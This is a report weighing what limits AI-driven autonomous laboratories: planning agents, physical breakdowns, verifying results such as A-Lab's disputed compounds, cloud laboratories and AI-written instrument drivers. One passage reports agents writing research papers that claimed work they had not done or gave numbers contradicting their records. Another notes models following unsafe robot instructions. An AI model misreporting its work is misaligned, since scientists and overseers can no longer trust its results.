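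Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues wrote in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (November 2026) that the step from analysing a result to designing the next experiment still needs a person every time. They had an agent choose which of 28 reaction mixtures to analyse, using stored results from a real instrument. It typically reached the best mixture at about the seventh measurement, against an average of 14.5 for random order, an acceleration factor of about 2. People had set up and prepared all 28 mixtures, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the agent with Bayesian optimisation.

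Two benchmarks from late 2026 show how the difficulty grows when an agent has more to decide. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), Wen and Liu give agents a fixed list of 604 to 20,000 possible designs, such as enzyme variants or alloys, and let them measure at most 11%. To pass, an agent must find enough good designs and submit a model that ranks unseen ones well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 72% of its trials, while ten agents together passed 51 of 180 trials. The hardest problem involved magnetic alloys with two separate regions of good compositions. Agents passed it in 5 of 30 attempts, and in nine attempts they never reached the second region. Every agent completed every round and submitted a valid model, so no trial failed because an agent couldn't operate the laboratory's interface.

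*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) has no fixed list, so agents have to design their own experiments, for example to find out why a measurement is wrong. Its 52 tasks come from the records of real laboratories. A second AI agent plays the laboratory. It accepts requests in ordinary language and either looks up the recorded result or calculates one from the laboratory's data. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 45.0 out of 100.

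This comes close to testing planning in a perfectly connected laboratory, because an agent can request more than 100 types of action without writing a driver. Wan and Zhu examined 16 runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero and traced 12 of the failures to decisions about experiments. Most often, the model accepted an explanation without testing it. In one task, a sugar measurement on oysters read about 30% too low. The model checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out as the cause, but it never tested the one-microlitre transfer, which was delivering only about 70% of the sample.

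More experiments rarely helped. Only 8 of Opus 5.5's 21 failed runs had used at least 90% of their budget, and doubling the budget turned only two failures into passes. This is some of the strongest evidence that planning and reasoning are the limit, because better-connected laboratories would mainly supply extra experiments.

However, a run scores zero if it misses any essential point. Replaying an expert route through each task scores 97.8, but that route comes from a record of what eventually worked, so a human expert starting from the same information as the agent would presumably score lower.

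Agents also struggle when no laboratory is involved. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to carry out follow-up studies that scientists had proposed for 15 of their own papers. The work needed only code and data, and about half of the problems required the agent to decide what experiment would answer the question. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Mismatched instruments cannot explain these failures, but some of them have more to do with honest reporting than with planning, and requiring a paper to meet every condition was again a strict test.

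### How to tell when planning has become the limit

The most direct test would be to improve one factor at a time in a well-connected laboratory. Suppose a campaign of 50 experiments reaches a yield of 60%. The laboratory could repeat the campaign with the same planner but 100 experiments, then with a better planner but only 50. If the extra experiments raise the yield to 62% and the better planner raises it to 75%, planning is the limit on what that laboratory finds. The planners should also be free to choose which variables to study. Otherwise, the test measures only how well each one searches a space that somebody else designed.

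Wan and Zhu have run the first half of this test in simulation, and the Liverpool trial resembles the second half in a real laboratory. Both support the view that planning is the limit. But they concern laboratories that already exist, and a group that cannot afford to connect its instruments will not reach the point where planning limits it.

The quality of a planner's choices is also a separate issue from its speed. If instruments stand idle while somebody decides what to do next, that suggests planning is too slow. Slow planning was not the problem in the fluorine campaign, although the agent's choices may still have reduced the yield.

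To test whether planning limits spread, a connected laboratory could open its equipment to scientists with no training in optimisation, give half of them a planning agent and the other half the usual software, and count how many start a second campaign without a specialist's help. Müller and colleagues' agent still needed an operator, who gave it 69 rounds of instructions during the fluorine campaign. If many more scientists came back when they had the agent, planning would be limiting adoption as well as results. If most stayed away because their samples did not fit the robot, a better planner would not bring them back.

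## The case that physical work and verification are the limit

Some argue that physical work limits how many experiments a laboratory completes, and that verification limits how many of its results anyone can rely on. Even a laboratory with standard interfaces and an excellent planner can stop because a line clogs, a sample foams or air leaks into a vial. If it keeps running, its results are still of little use until somebody confirms them.

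*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), a survey covering materials such as gels, supports the first claim. It attributes failures less to slightly weak optimisers than to physical problems that make the experimental loop unreliable, such as mixtures that separate, gels that set too early and dispensers that clog. But it traces many of these failures to planners that have no model of what the equipment can do, so better planning would prevent some of them.

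### Moving battery chemistry onto robots

*Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes how much work can come before the first autonomous experiment. Their group at Argonne National Laboratory was studying flow batteries, which store energy in dissolved molecules. The charged molecules slowly decay. The group wanted solvents in which they last, so it had to time the decay in many mixtures while keeping out air, which attacks most of these molecules.

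The group's usual method detects the unpaired electrons in the charged molecules. A chemist working in a glovebox uses a long needle to fill a capillary one millimetre wide, then seals it in an airtight tube for the one to four weeks of measurement. The method is reliable but slow. In an earlier project, 15 combinations took four months of instrument time. The best solvents take the longest to test because the molecules hardly decay in them.

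The group next tried nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) on an instrument whose robot could load 120 sample tubes. The standard caps let in air, and the robot's gripper could not handle the airtight tubes that chemists normally use. A silicone cone topped with melted wax kept the air out, but somebody had to fit it by hand. The spectra were also hard for software to interpret because their peaks overlapped and moved during the reaction.

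Gas chromatography gave clearer signals, but its needle pierced the vial's seal at each sampling and let air in. A nitrogen-filled canopy slowed the leak but didn't stop it. The group had to keep preparing fresh vials, and studying four chemical systems took 500 injections over 50 days.

The method that finally worked was a plate reader, which measures the colour of up to 384 small samples on one plate. In the first test, air seeped through the sealing film and bleached the samples from the top down, so the group bought a reader to use inside a glovebox. Two readers eventually handled 768 samples a week. Many plates are designed for water-based biology and made of polystyrene, which battery solvents dissolve. One solvent turned its well black almost immediately. Glass-coated plates survived, though their price could rule them out for long campaigns. Condensation under the seals distorted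 the readings, and a misaligned robot once picked up the whole plate.

The limit on throughput then moved a final time, to sourcing chemicals. The study needed about 150, and more than half had to be bought, often from small suppliers. The planner's acceleration factor was only 2 to 3 compared with a well-designed random trial. Robertson and colleagues conclude that "the digital component is often the easiest part".

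A common interface would have solved few of these problems:

| Problem | Main cause | Would a standard help? |
|---|---|---|
| Air enters when a needle pierces the seal | Physical | No |
| Stable mixtures take weeks to decay | Physical | No, but measuring many at once helps |
| Solvents dissolve the plates | Physical | No |
| The gripper cannot handle airtight tubes | Mismatched labware | Yes, a standard for tubes and caps |
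| The robot is misaligned with narrow wells | Both | Partly, by giving exact plate dimensions |
| Chemicals are slow to obtain | Supply | No |

The agreed footprint for plates is one of the most successful standards in laboratory automation, but it did not stop the plates from dissolving. The tubes are a better example for supporters of interoperability, because the group has since worked with a manufacturer on airtight tubes and caps that robots can handle and that other laboratories could also use.

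Slow, air-sensitive reactions are an unusually hard test. The fluorine campaign on RoboChem-Flex, by contrast, produced a result about once an hour. The digital part may also have looked easy because five of the study's 11 authors worked on its robotics and software, and Argonne has its own facility for autonomous experiments. A group without such colleagues might well find the software harder, as would be expected if interoperability were the bottleneck.

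### Breakdowns and the cost of attending to them

Physical problems continue after a laboratory is working. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026, Scientific American) reports that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty supply of powder can halt A-Lab overnight. The robots cannot always recover by themselves, so a graduate student gets an alert, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely.

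*Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns* describes a four-day synchrotron run monitored by five people. Bubbles formed in the capillary, and samples missed the X-ray beam. Pumps also stopped responding, sometimes because of a queue error or a brief loss of Wi-Fi, so some of the faults were in the connections. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute many interrupted transfers to instruments failing to communicate or coordinate. A breakdown is therefore not necessarily evidence against interoperability being the bottleneck.

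Few laboratories publish failure rates, but A-Lab reports errors in about 4% of runs at its powder-recovery step. At the pace of A-Lab's best-known campaign, about 21 samples a day, that step alone would require intervention nearly once a day. Small error rates also compound across steps. If each of n steps fails independently with probability p, the chance of finishing without a fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% failure rate per step, a 20-step workflow finishes without a fault 82% of the time, and a 100-step workflow only 37%. Cutting the rate to 0.1% raises the figure for 100 steps to 90%.

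AutoLabs uses AI agents to turn a chemist's request into instructions for a robot. According to R&D World, the instructions loaded without fault for four of five test experiments, but the robot fully carried out only two. Some of that gap may be due to steps the robot is not equipped to do, rather than to breakdowns.

Downtime is hard to compare because laboratories rarely run for the same length of time or with the same amount of help. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs in chemistry*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) want laboratories to report how long they can run with and without assistance. Their own droplet reactor could run for a month, but one ingredient degraded within two days, so someone had to keep making more. Most studies that use such miniature flow systems demonstrate only hours of operation.

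The need for attendance can limit how many laboratories adopt AI-driven experimentation, as well as how fast they work. Suppose equipment and integration again cost $500,000 each per laboratory, but attendance adds $200,000 a year for five years. Each laboratory then costs $2 million, and a $12 million budget pays for six. Halving the integration cost would still pay for only six. Halving the attendance cost would pay for eight. These figures are invented, but they show why a funder needs to know the running costs before deciding that integration is the bottleneck.

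Automated laboratories may come to need less human supervision. RoboChem-Flex already recovers from the device errors it recognises, and Möller and colleagues set it to call a person if the same unexpected fault occurs twice in a row. Wu and colleagues let people steer a robot arm from a workstation to finish an interrupted transfer, replace a missing vial holder or pick up a dropped vial. With such tools, one person could perhaps look after several laboratories, though the trials were small and the faults were staged.

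### Skill that nobody wrote down

Manual experiments also depend on things that chemists do without recording them. For example, a written procedure is unlikely to include checking whether a vial is crooked. *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* points out that chemists watch their work and correct mistakes as they happen, while robots in autonomous workflows usually move without checking whether anything has gone wrong.

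Some of this skill can be turned into settings. The Argonne robot needed flow rates that differed by a factor of ten to dispense thick liquids accurately, and the right rate also depended on the size of the pipette tip. A person would presumably just slow down. Once the right settings are known, other laboratories can use them, and a good standard for procedures would have a place to record them.

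It is harder to write down how to notice something unexpected. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes software for checking liquid-handling robots, warns that some physical failures never appear in the robot's log. The planner then learns from a bad result, as happened when RAISE recorded failed measurements as ordinary angles. A chemist at the bench might have noticed a failure such as an empty well.

### What A-Lab made

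A-Lab is the best-known example of the verification problem. In November 2023 its builders announced 41 novel compounds from 58 targets after 17 days of operation. Their paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, has since been retitled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). Its corrected abstract gives 36 compounds from 57 targets and no longer describes them as novel.

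The targets came from databases of calculated crystal structures. Models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes for each target. After the robots made a sample, software identified its compounds from the X-ray diffraction pattern and checked the result by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. If the target made up half of the product or less, another algorithm suggested new recipes.

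Only 30% of the 353 recipes A-Lab tried produced their target. Of the 17 targets it never obtained, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. People obtained two more targets by regrinding the products of failed attempts and heating them to higher temperatures, which are standard techniques that A-Lab's planner could not choose. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) notes that recovering these targets did not show a need for new robot hardware, so the two failures may reflect limits in planning as much as in physical work.

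The main criticism was about what A-Lab had made. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 36 compounds that the original paper had classed as full successes. (The corrected paper's figure of 36 counts a different set.) They found errors in the analysis of 35. In 18 cases the model fitted the pattern very poorly, often missing strong peaks. In eight, the structure used for the fit was not the one predicted, and three compounds were already in the standard database.

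The most common error, in 24 cases, was in how the atoms were arranged. The predicted crystals had each metal in its own set of positions, but known compounds had the same metals mixed at random across them, and there was no evidence that A-Lab had made the ordered version. For example, one predicted magnesium nickel oxide should have produced a peak near 21.1 degrees, but the sample had no such peak. Five other products were probably known relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

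Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, had already answered early criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reported that he posted more data to support the syntheses and accepted that a person could do a better refinement. He wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

The experiments took 17 days, and the formal correction came more than two years later, in 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound because it was in the training data by mistake. They reanalysed the X-ray diffraction patterns for the remaining 40 successes by hand, and reviewers checked the work. They confirmed 36, but X-ray diffraction alone could not settle the other four. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, and not necessarily new to science.

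Both sides can be right about much of this. In the corrected paper, a target counts as made even if its atoms are partly disordered, so the most common objection is now much more about whether the compounds were new than about whether A-Lab made them. The dispute over the poor fits is less settled. Szymanski and colleagues say that, for each of the 36, only a model containing the target fits the pattern satisfactorily, whereas Leeman and colleagues had explained some samples as mixtures of known compounds.

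Confirming 36 of 40 would be respectable for routine synthesis, but claims of discovery need a much lower error rate because real discoveries are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 samples contain a new compound. Software that recognises all 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest will report about 60 discoveries, about 50 of them false. Running more samples through the same analysis would produce more real discoveries and more false ones in the same proportion.

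A-Lab's instruments were already connected, and faults in its robots did not cause the disputed identifications, so the case is strong evidence that integration is not enough to produce reliable findings. It is weaker evidence about how many laboratories get built, since the controversy did not stop A-Lab from operating or investors from funding new companies.

### How the AISLE roadmap changed

The first AISLE roadmap blamed fragmentation for holding the field back. A year later, in July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues described interoperability as the concrete advance so far in the new generation of autonomous laboratories, with safety and the ability to generate hypotheses still mostly aspirations. They wrote that producing a candidate discovery is "no longer the hard part" and that the difficulty is now in verifying it. Verification was a side issue in the first roadmap but now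 has its own section and milestones.

They cite the A-Lab correction as a cautionary case, along with a similar dispute over a material proposed by a generative model. Critics said that material had the same structure as a compound known for decades. They also distinguish checking that a workflow ran correctly from checking that its result matches physical reality. Checking the result is harder in chemistry than in mathematics, where a machine can often check the answer.

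If verification is the limit, adding laboratories may achieve little. Suppose a group of laboratories produces 200 candidate materials a month and the available specialists can check 30. Doubling the number of laboratories would add 200 candidates a month to the queue without increasing the number confirmed, unless the new laboratories brought their own specialists.

Still, the new roadmap does not present interoperability as solved. It marks none of the 14 milestones of 2025 as achieved. Six are partly achieved, seven are open, and one has been redefined. Common instrument interfaces are partly achieved, but most instruments still come without a standard interface. The biggest improvements were in orchestration and in protocols that connect AI agents to tools and each other. Both can improve quickly even if laboratories still need hand-written drivers for instruments such as furnaces.

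Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also say that hardware has improved more slowly than software, and that common interfaces achieve little if nobody can rearrange the equipment beneath them. Their change of emphasis matters because they had publicly argued for the other view and still want to build the network. But this is their judgement about the field, and they did not measure how much each problem holds it back.

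### Whether sharing data is itself verification

Supporters of interoperability can reasonably reply that sharing data and repeating experiments elsewhere are ways to verify results. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* calls for error rates at each step and for records complete enough that other laboratories can replicate the work. This kind of checking is slow if laboratories cannot exchange procedures or read each other's data.

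The A-Lab dispute supports the reply. Leeman and colleagues worked from the published graphs, which they traced with software. The software had trouble recognising the green dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed the pattern from the fitted curve and the curve showing the difference between the measurements and the fit. They also lacked the settings used to collect the data. The original files and their metadata would have given them better data without this work. A record of the compounds in the training data might also have exposed the leaked one before publication.

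Metadata help less if the equipment never detected the problem. If a robot's log records a successful transfer into a well that is empty, sharing the log passes on the mistake. A second laboratory that repeated the experiment would probably notice the discrepancy, because its robot is unlikely to miss the same well.

Repeating an experiment in a second laboratory catches fewer errors if both laboratories tend to make the same ones. Suppose automated analysis misidentifies 10% of compounds. If the second laboratory's errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 1% of compounds. If it uses the same software and the same kind of measurement, both could be wrong about close to 10%. Some of A-Lab's compounds combined antimony with tin, indium or hafnium. These elements scatter X-rays so similarly that diffraction could hardly show whether the atoms were ordered, and repeating it in more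 laboratories would not have settled the question.

A different kind of measurement could, but few laboratories own every instrument they might need. Compatible sample holders and good metadata would make it easier to send A-Lab's four inconclusive samples elsewhere. Interoperability can make checking easier and help laboratories catch many errors in how an experiment was run, but somebody still has to think of the rival explanation and choose a measurement that could rule it out. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that until software could handle mixed atomic positions, a knowledgeable person would have to determine what such a laboratory had made.

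That software may be coming. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe an agent for Rietveld refinement that flags patterns it can't handle instead of forcing a fit. Laboratories could share the agent much as they share planners if it proves reliable and can read their diffraction files.

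## The case for large central laboratories that need no common standard

Few groups can afford every instrument they might need, but many could share a laboratory that has them. Supporters of central laboratories would enlarge a few sites, each with one owner and one software system, and let outsiders run experiments there remotely. Scientists would not need to know which robot handled their samples, just as cloud computing customers do not need to know which machines run their programs. Even if two central laboratories were completely incompatible, scientists who used only one of them would not be affected.

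On this view, the number of laboratories is a poor measure of how far AI-driven experimentation has spread. The number of groups that can use a laboratory matters more, and it can grow without any new sites.

Vescovi, Ginsburg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a modular architecture for science factories*, blame slow adoption partly on the variety of instruments that exploratory research needs. They want sites that serve thousands of scientists and achieve economies of scale on routine tasks. Integration is a good candidate for such savings, because a site with one control program needs only one driver for each type of instrument, however many customers it has. In another invented example, connecting 400 types at $20,000 each costs $8 million. Each group's share is $500,000 if 16 groups split the cost, the same as integrating a separate laboratory in the earlier example, and falls to $20,000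 if 400 groups do.

Sharing can also keep equipment busy. The platform in the fluorine campaign stood idle for 94 of 128 hours, time that other people's experiments could have filled. Sharing also lets scarce specialists support more researchers. According to 95.5 WSB's *Georgia Tech launches new cloud lab aimed at speeding up research* (2026), users of the Georgia Tech laboratory can avoid spending weeks on site learning to operate specialised equipment.

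### From submitted code to returned data

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that outsiders run remotely through software. It is also autonomous if a software planner chooses the experiments, but a chemist at home may choose them instead.

Customers of Emerald Cloud Lab, a company in Austin, Texas, ship in their samples and design an experiment in an application called Command Center, according to the company's *See How It Works*. They can also write the experiment as code in the company's Symbolic Lab Language. The code can refer to the commands, samples, containers and instruments catalogued in Emerald Cloud Lab's *Documentation Center*. Software then coordinates the work, and the results go into a database that the customer can search and analyse remotely.

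People still do some of the work between instruments at Emerald. On a remote visit, The Guardian found a few staff loading instruments by following on-screen instructions. Vescovi and colleagues note that people also carry materials between the robotic stations. Using people avoids many physical mismatches, since a person can move a vial to an instrument that no robot arm reaches, but the laboratory then pays wages in place of some of the integration cost.

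Emerald has operated at a large scale. The Wolfram Library Archive reports that Emerald's language had run more than a million procedures by 2025 and covers over 400 instrument models. The evidence that customers benefit is weaker. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Publish Faster & Cheaper with a Cloud Lab* claims that a scientist processes 7,064 samples a year there, against 2,220 in a traditional laboratory, and that a paper costs $107,600 instead of $146,300. These are marketing figures, and the company provides the study behind them only on request.

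Carnegie Mellon University chose to copy Emerald's laboratory, a plan MacDonald calls a "carbon copy" in *Building the World's First University Cloud Lab*. Tradeline's *Carnegie Mellon to Open First-Ever Academic Cloud Lab* (2023) puts the cost at $40 million for more than 200 instruments. According to a Carnegie Mellon job advertisement, *Scientific Operations*, the two sites use the same software, so every operation can run at either one. Central laboratories can therefore multiply without an industry standard if each new site buys the whole system. Buying a whole system is less attractive to a university that already owns most of its instruments. The project was also delayed. When Carnegie Mellon University (2021) announced it, the university expected to finish in summer 2022, but by January 2023 the opening had moved to that autumn.

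### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

The best-documented test of an AI planner in a cloud laboratory comes from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 could find a cheaper way to make a fluorescent protein. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which relies on the contents of broken-up bacteria, called lysate, instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the other ingredients to mix with the lysate and the DNA that encodes the protein.

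GPT-5 wrote each design as a file describing a 384-well plate, usually with 78 mixtures, each repeated four times. Software checked that the reagents were in stock and the volumes were possible. Other software turned the file into a run on Ginkgo's machines in Boston, which dispensed the liquids, incubated the plate and measured its fluorescence. The results went back to GPT-5 for the next round.

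OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives the total as more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues give the same total, but they attribute 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates to GPT-5's six rounds of designs. The larger count presumably includes other test plates. Either way, the work took six months, and only two of the 480 plates turned out to have fundamental design flaws. (The team had asked for twice as many designs as it needed, because some failed the software's checks.)

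The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 calculated from another group's published results. It made 27% more protein per litre, and each litre cost about 23% less. Not all of this improvement came from GPT-5. Based on the published figures, about four-fifths of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, and the workflow set those amounts for every well. Ginkgo's staff also improved the lysate and changed the DNA design after the third round. GPT-5 then gained internet access, more data and the other group's paper at the same time, so the effect of its own reasoning is hard to isolate.

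The experiment is stronger evidence for the division of labour that central laboratories offer than for the claim that they make experiments cheap. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instrument workflows, so GPT-5 could design thousands of experiments without writing a driver. But Smith and colleagues say that reagents and consumables dominate the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories, and these costs rise with every experiment, however many customers share the robots.

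Investors in Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs are also betting on single-owner laboratories, but their investments reflect expectations rather than laboratory results. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic has opened its own biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its Claude models will direct robots.

### Depending on one operator

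Customers of a central laboratory depend on its operator to keep offering the service. Strateos, an early cloud laboratory company, had more than 200 instruments at two sites in California, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Strateos shifts strategy to on-site cloud labs* (2023). In April 2023 it announced that it would focus on designing and building private cloud laboratories at customers' own sites. It attributed the change to demand and said it had completed multimillion-dollar design programmes for two of the 20 largest biopharmaceutical companies.

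A company changing its strategy has reason to say that customers wanted the change. But if that is accurate, some of the customers best able to pay for a central laboratory preferred to have their own. That would mean more sites, and a greater need for interoperability unless those customers all bought the same software.

Strateos also ran a robotic laboratory in San Diego for the drug company Eli Lilly. Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly sells Life Sciences Studio lab to Arctoris* reports that Lilly sold most of it to Arctoris, a contract research company, four years after launching it, and that Arctoris moved the automation platform to Oxford. The equipment remained useful, but not to any scientist in California who had relied on dropping off samples.

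Emerald has also moved. *Digital biotech company cuts jobs, shuts down San Francisco offices* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the company planned to cut 30 jobs in San Francisco and blamed a lack of suitable premises. It kept the shared model, and Emerald Cloud Lab (2023) described its new site in Austin as 700% larger.

### What the menu leaves out

Central laboratories offer only the experiments that their staff have prepared. Smith and colleagues let GPT-5 change the mixture but not the steps for testing it, so that it would not spend time debugging procedures. Staff could still add reagents. GPT-5 suggested more than 20, and Ginkgo bought those it could find, though most of the suggested enzymes were not for sale. New kinds of equipment are harder to add because the operator has to expect enough demand for them, and unusual experiments, such as the airtight battery measurements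 at Argonne, may never attract it.

Customers with money can sometimes add to what a central laboratory offers. Asimov, a biotechnology company, plans to set up high-throughput protein production inside Boston University's cloud laboratory and use the data to train its models.

Shipping is another limit, one that cloud computing does not have. If the fluorine campaign had needed an overnight delivery before each of its 23 experiments, it would have taken more than three weeks, even though the platform ran for only 34 hours. Ginkgo avoided this delay by keeping the ingredients in its laboratory, so GPT-5 could plan a new round without waiting for a customer's shipment. Central laboratories therefore suit searches that combine materials already in stock. They are less suitable when every round needs a new sample from elsewhere, or when the sample decays in transit.

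### Taking a procedure elsewhere

Customers who want to leave a central laboratory may have nowhere else to run their procedures, even if they own them. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *CloudCase Pragma x ECL*, the company Pragma fully owns the procedures it has written in Symbolic Lab Language. Emerald Cloud Lab (2023) has also made the language open source for research use, so others can read and extend it. But Wolfram's *Emerald Cloud Lab* describes the language as an extension of Wolfram Language. Another laboratory would also need drivers for its own instruments to run Pragma's code. Carnegie Mellon's laboratory can run Emerald's procedures because it has the same software and was planned as a copy of Emerald's.

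Supporters can reply that most customers want results and not procedures. Ginkgo Bioworks now sells the improved reaction mix, and a buyer can use it without any of Ginkgo's robots. A buyer may not get the same yield, though, because the mixtures behaved very differently in different containers. Smith and colleagues retested six of the best, including these three:

| Mixture | Cost per gram in tubes | Yield in tubes (g/L) | Yield in 96-well plates (g/L) | Yield in 384-well plates (g/L) |
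|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1777863_77 | $422 | 3.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| 1793122_35 | $430 | 3.04 | 1.52 | 0.72 |
| 1794089_36 | $470 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 0.53 |

The mixture with the headline cost had the lowest yield of the six in both kinds of plate. The mixture with the lowest yield in tubes had the highest yield in 96-well plates. Smith and colleagues think the main reason is that the containers let in different amounts of oxygen.

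### The same mismatches inside one site

People had to set up reactions by hand for the tube measurements, so the difference between containers was already a problem within Ginkgo's own project. Incubation time was another problem. The standard was 20 hours without shaking, but this sometimes stretched to 30 when the laboratory was busy, and some plates instead spent six hours in a different incubator that shook them. From the fourth round, GPT-5 received the actual times along with other metadata. A central laboratory has to record such details for its own planner, even if it never shares data.

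Large sites also tend to need modular equipment, because they keep adding and replacing instruments. Ginkgo puts each instrument on a cart with a robot arm, and a track carries plates between carts. This still depends on the industry's standard format for plates.

At Argonne, Vescovi and colleagues gave 15 devices an interface with the same six functions, which include describing the device, performing an action and reporting whether it is busy. Each device still needed software to translate these requests, using one of three communication methods. The available actions also differed between devices. One plate reader had an action for measuring a sample, while the other had only actions for opening and closing its lid. A program written for the first could contact the second but not request a measurement in the same way.

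A single owner can deal with these mismatches more easily because it can choose one format, buy matching equipment and require every team to follow its rules, without persuading rival manufacturers or independent laboratories to agree. Centralising also lets more users share the cost of integration, although it does not remove the need for that work.

### Central sites joined by standards

The United States is now trying both approaches at once. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has awarded $380 million over four years to 20 teams for a network of cloud laboratories. NSF had planned only six sites and $100 million in its call for proposals, *Test Bed* (2025). Each node of the network is in one place and serves outside users remotely, but the nodes must also offer open, standardised interfaces and work together on common procedures, metadata and data formats. The Astera Institute, a philanthropy,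 is adding more than $20 million, partly to standardise metadata and data.

NSF evidently does not expect central laboratories to make standards unnecessary. One reason is that the nodes specialise. Boston University (2026), which received $20 million for its biotechnology node, wants studies to be able to move between laboratories as they progress. Douglas Densmore, who founded the university's cloud laboratory, argues that the network cannot grow if laboratories in California and New York each do things their own way. Only existing facilities could apply, so the nodes also start with equipment and software that were not chosen to be compatible.

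The network could show how much standards add once scientists have remote access to a large site. NSF expects some users to run experiments across several nodes and others to test a workflow before building it in their own laboratories. Both groups need to move procedures or data between sites. If most users finish their work at one node, access will have mattered more to them than common standards.

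## The case that AI agents will write the connections themselves

Groups that want to connect their instruments or sites have so far had to agree on a standard or pay specialists to write custom code. Some developers now expect AI agents to do the specialists' work by reading an instrument's manual, writing its driver and testing it. They see fragmentation as a real problem that is quickly becoming cheap to overcome. Much of integration is reading documentation and writing code, which language models do well, and no manufacturer has to agree first. If an instrument accepts no commands from outside software, an agent can still operate the manufacturer's program on the screen, as a person would.

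Agents have already helped connect instruments in several laboratories. It is less clear how much time they saved, or whether drivers make up enough of a laboratory's cost for the savings to let more groups afford one.

### How the Model Hardware Standard works

The best-known attempt is the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which Anthropic released to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026. Anthropic developed it with Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. Connecting an incubator, for example, would go roughly like this:

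1. A person or an agent writes a driver. It translates a few basic commands, such as "read" the temperature or "write" a new one, into the commands that the incubator accepts.
2. The user adds tags in ordinary language with facts that the code does not reveal, for example that the chamber takes two hours longer than the display to reach its target. An agent can interview the user to collect them.
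3. The driver turns the tags into a reference file. The file lists what the incubator measures, which settings an agent can change and which safety limits the driver will enforce.
4. The driver makes the incubator visible on the network in a common format, so an agent that has never used it can find it and read the file.
5. The agent operates the incubator through typed commands, code or the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other software. It reads the results and adjusts the settings.
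6. For work that is very long or very fast, the agent saves a series of commands as a script, which then runs without it.

In an example from Anthropic, Claude had to align a laser. It moved the beam, checked the effect through a camera and tried again until it learned how the controls behaved. It then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command and no further reasoning.

The safety limits belong in the driver because the agent might not refuse a dangerous request. Bai and colleagues cite tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions. MBF Bioscience, which makes the microscope software ScanImage, is testing an MHS driver that checks the whole configuration before a scan can start. The driver lets an agent change only a few settings during the scan, and an emergency stop goes straight to the hardware without waiting behind other commands.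 But the limits depend on correct information, so if somebody enters the wrong maximum temperature in a tag, the driver will enforce it.

LAP's digital cards would hold much of the same information, but laboratories have already used MHS on real equipment.

### What the first users found

noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a company blog post, summarises several early users' accounts of their projects. In one, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and several cameras across three computers. The liquid handler accepted scripts from other Windows programs, the arm followed a scheduler that watched a folder for job files, and the plate reader could be controlled only through an on-screen program. Writing the drivers and the software to coordinate the devices took about eight hours.

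That is clearly fast, but how much time it saves is uncertain. noze's summary compares it with the several weeks a vendor usually takes. Goodlede's *AI system helps lab devices 'talk' with each other*, which summarises a Nature news report on the test, gives the earlier setup time as months. A vendor's weeks presumably also include waiting for visits and parts, so they are hard to compare with eight hours of work.

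The Carnegie Mellon team then staged six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. This is the right kind of test but a small one, since a system that catches only 80% of faults would still catch all six about a quarter of the time. In the experiment itself, the highest concentration saturated the signal, so the agent discarded the plate and repeated the run over a narrower range without human help.

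Zihao Song, a PhD student at the University of Washington, connected six instruments in under a week, including writing the drivers. If other students can do the same, the shortage of specialists matters less than supporters of the interoperability case think. But Song also built an agent-supervised system for copying DNA and linked a robot arm to a liquid handler, so Song may not be a typical student.

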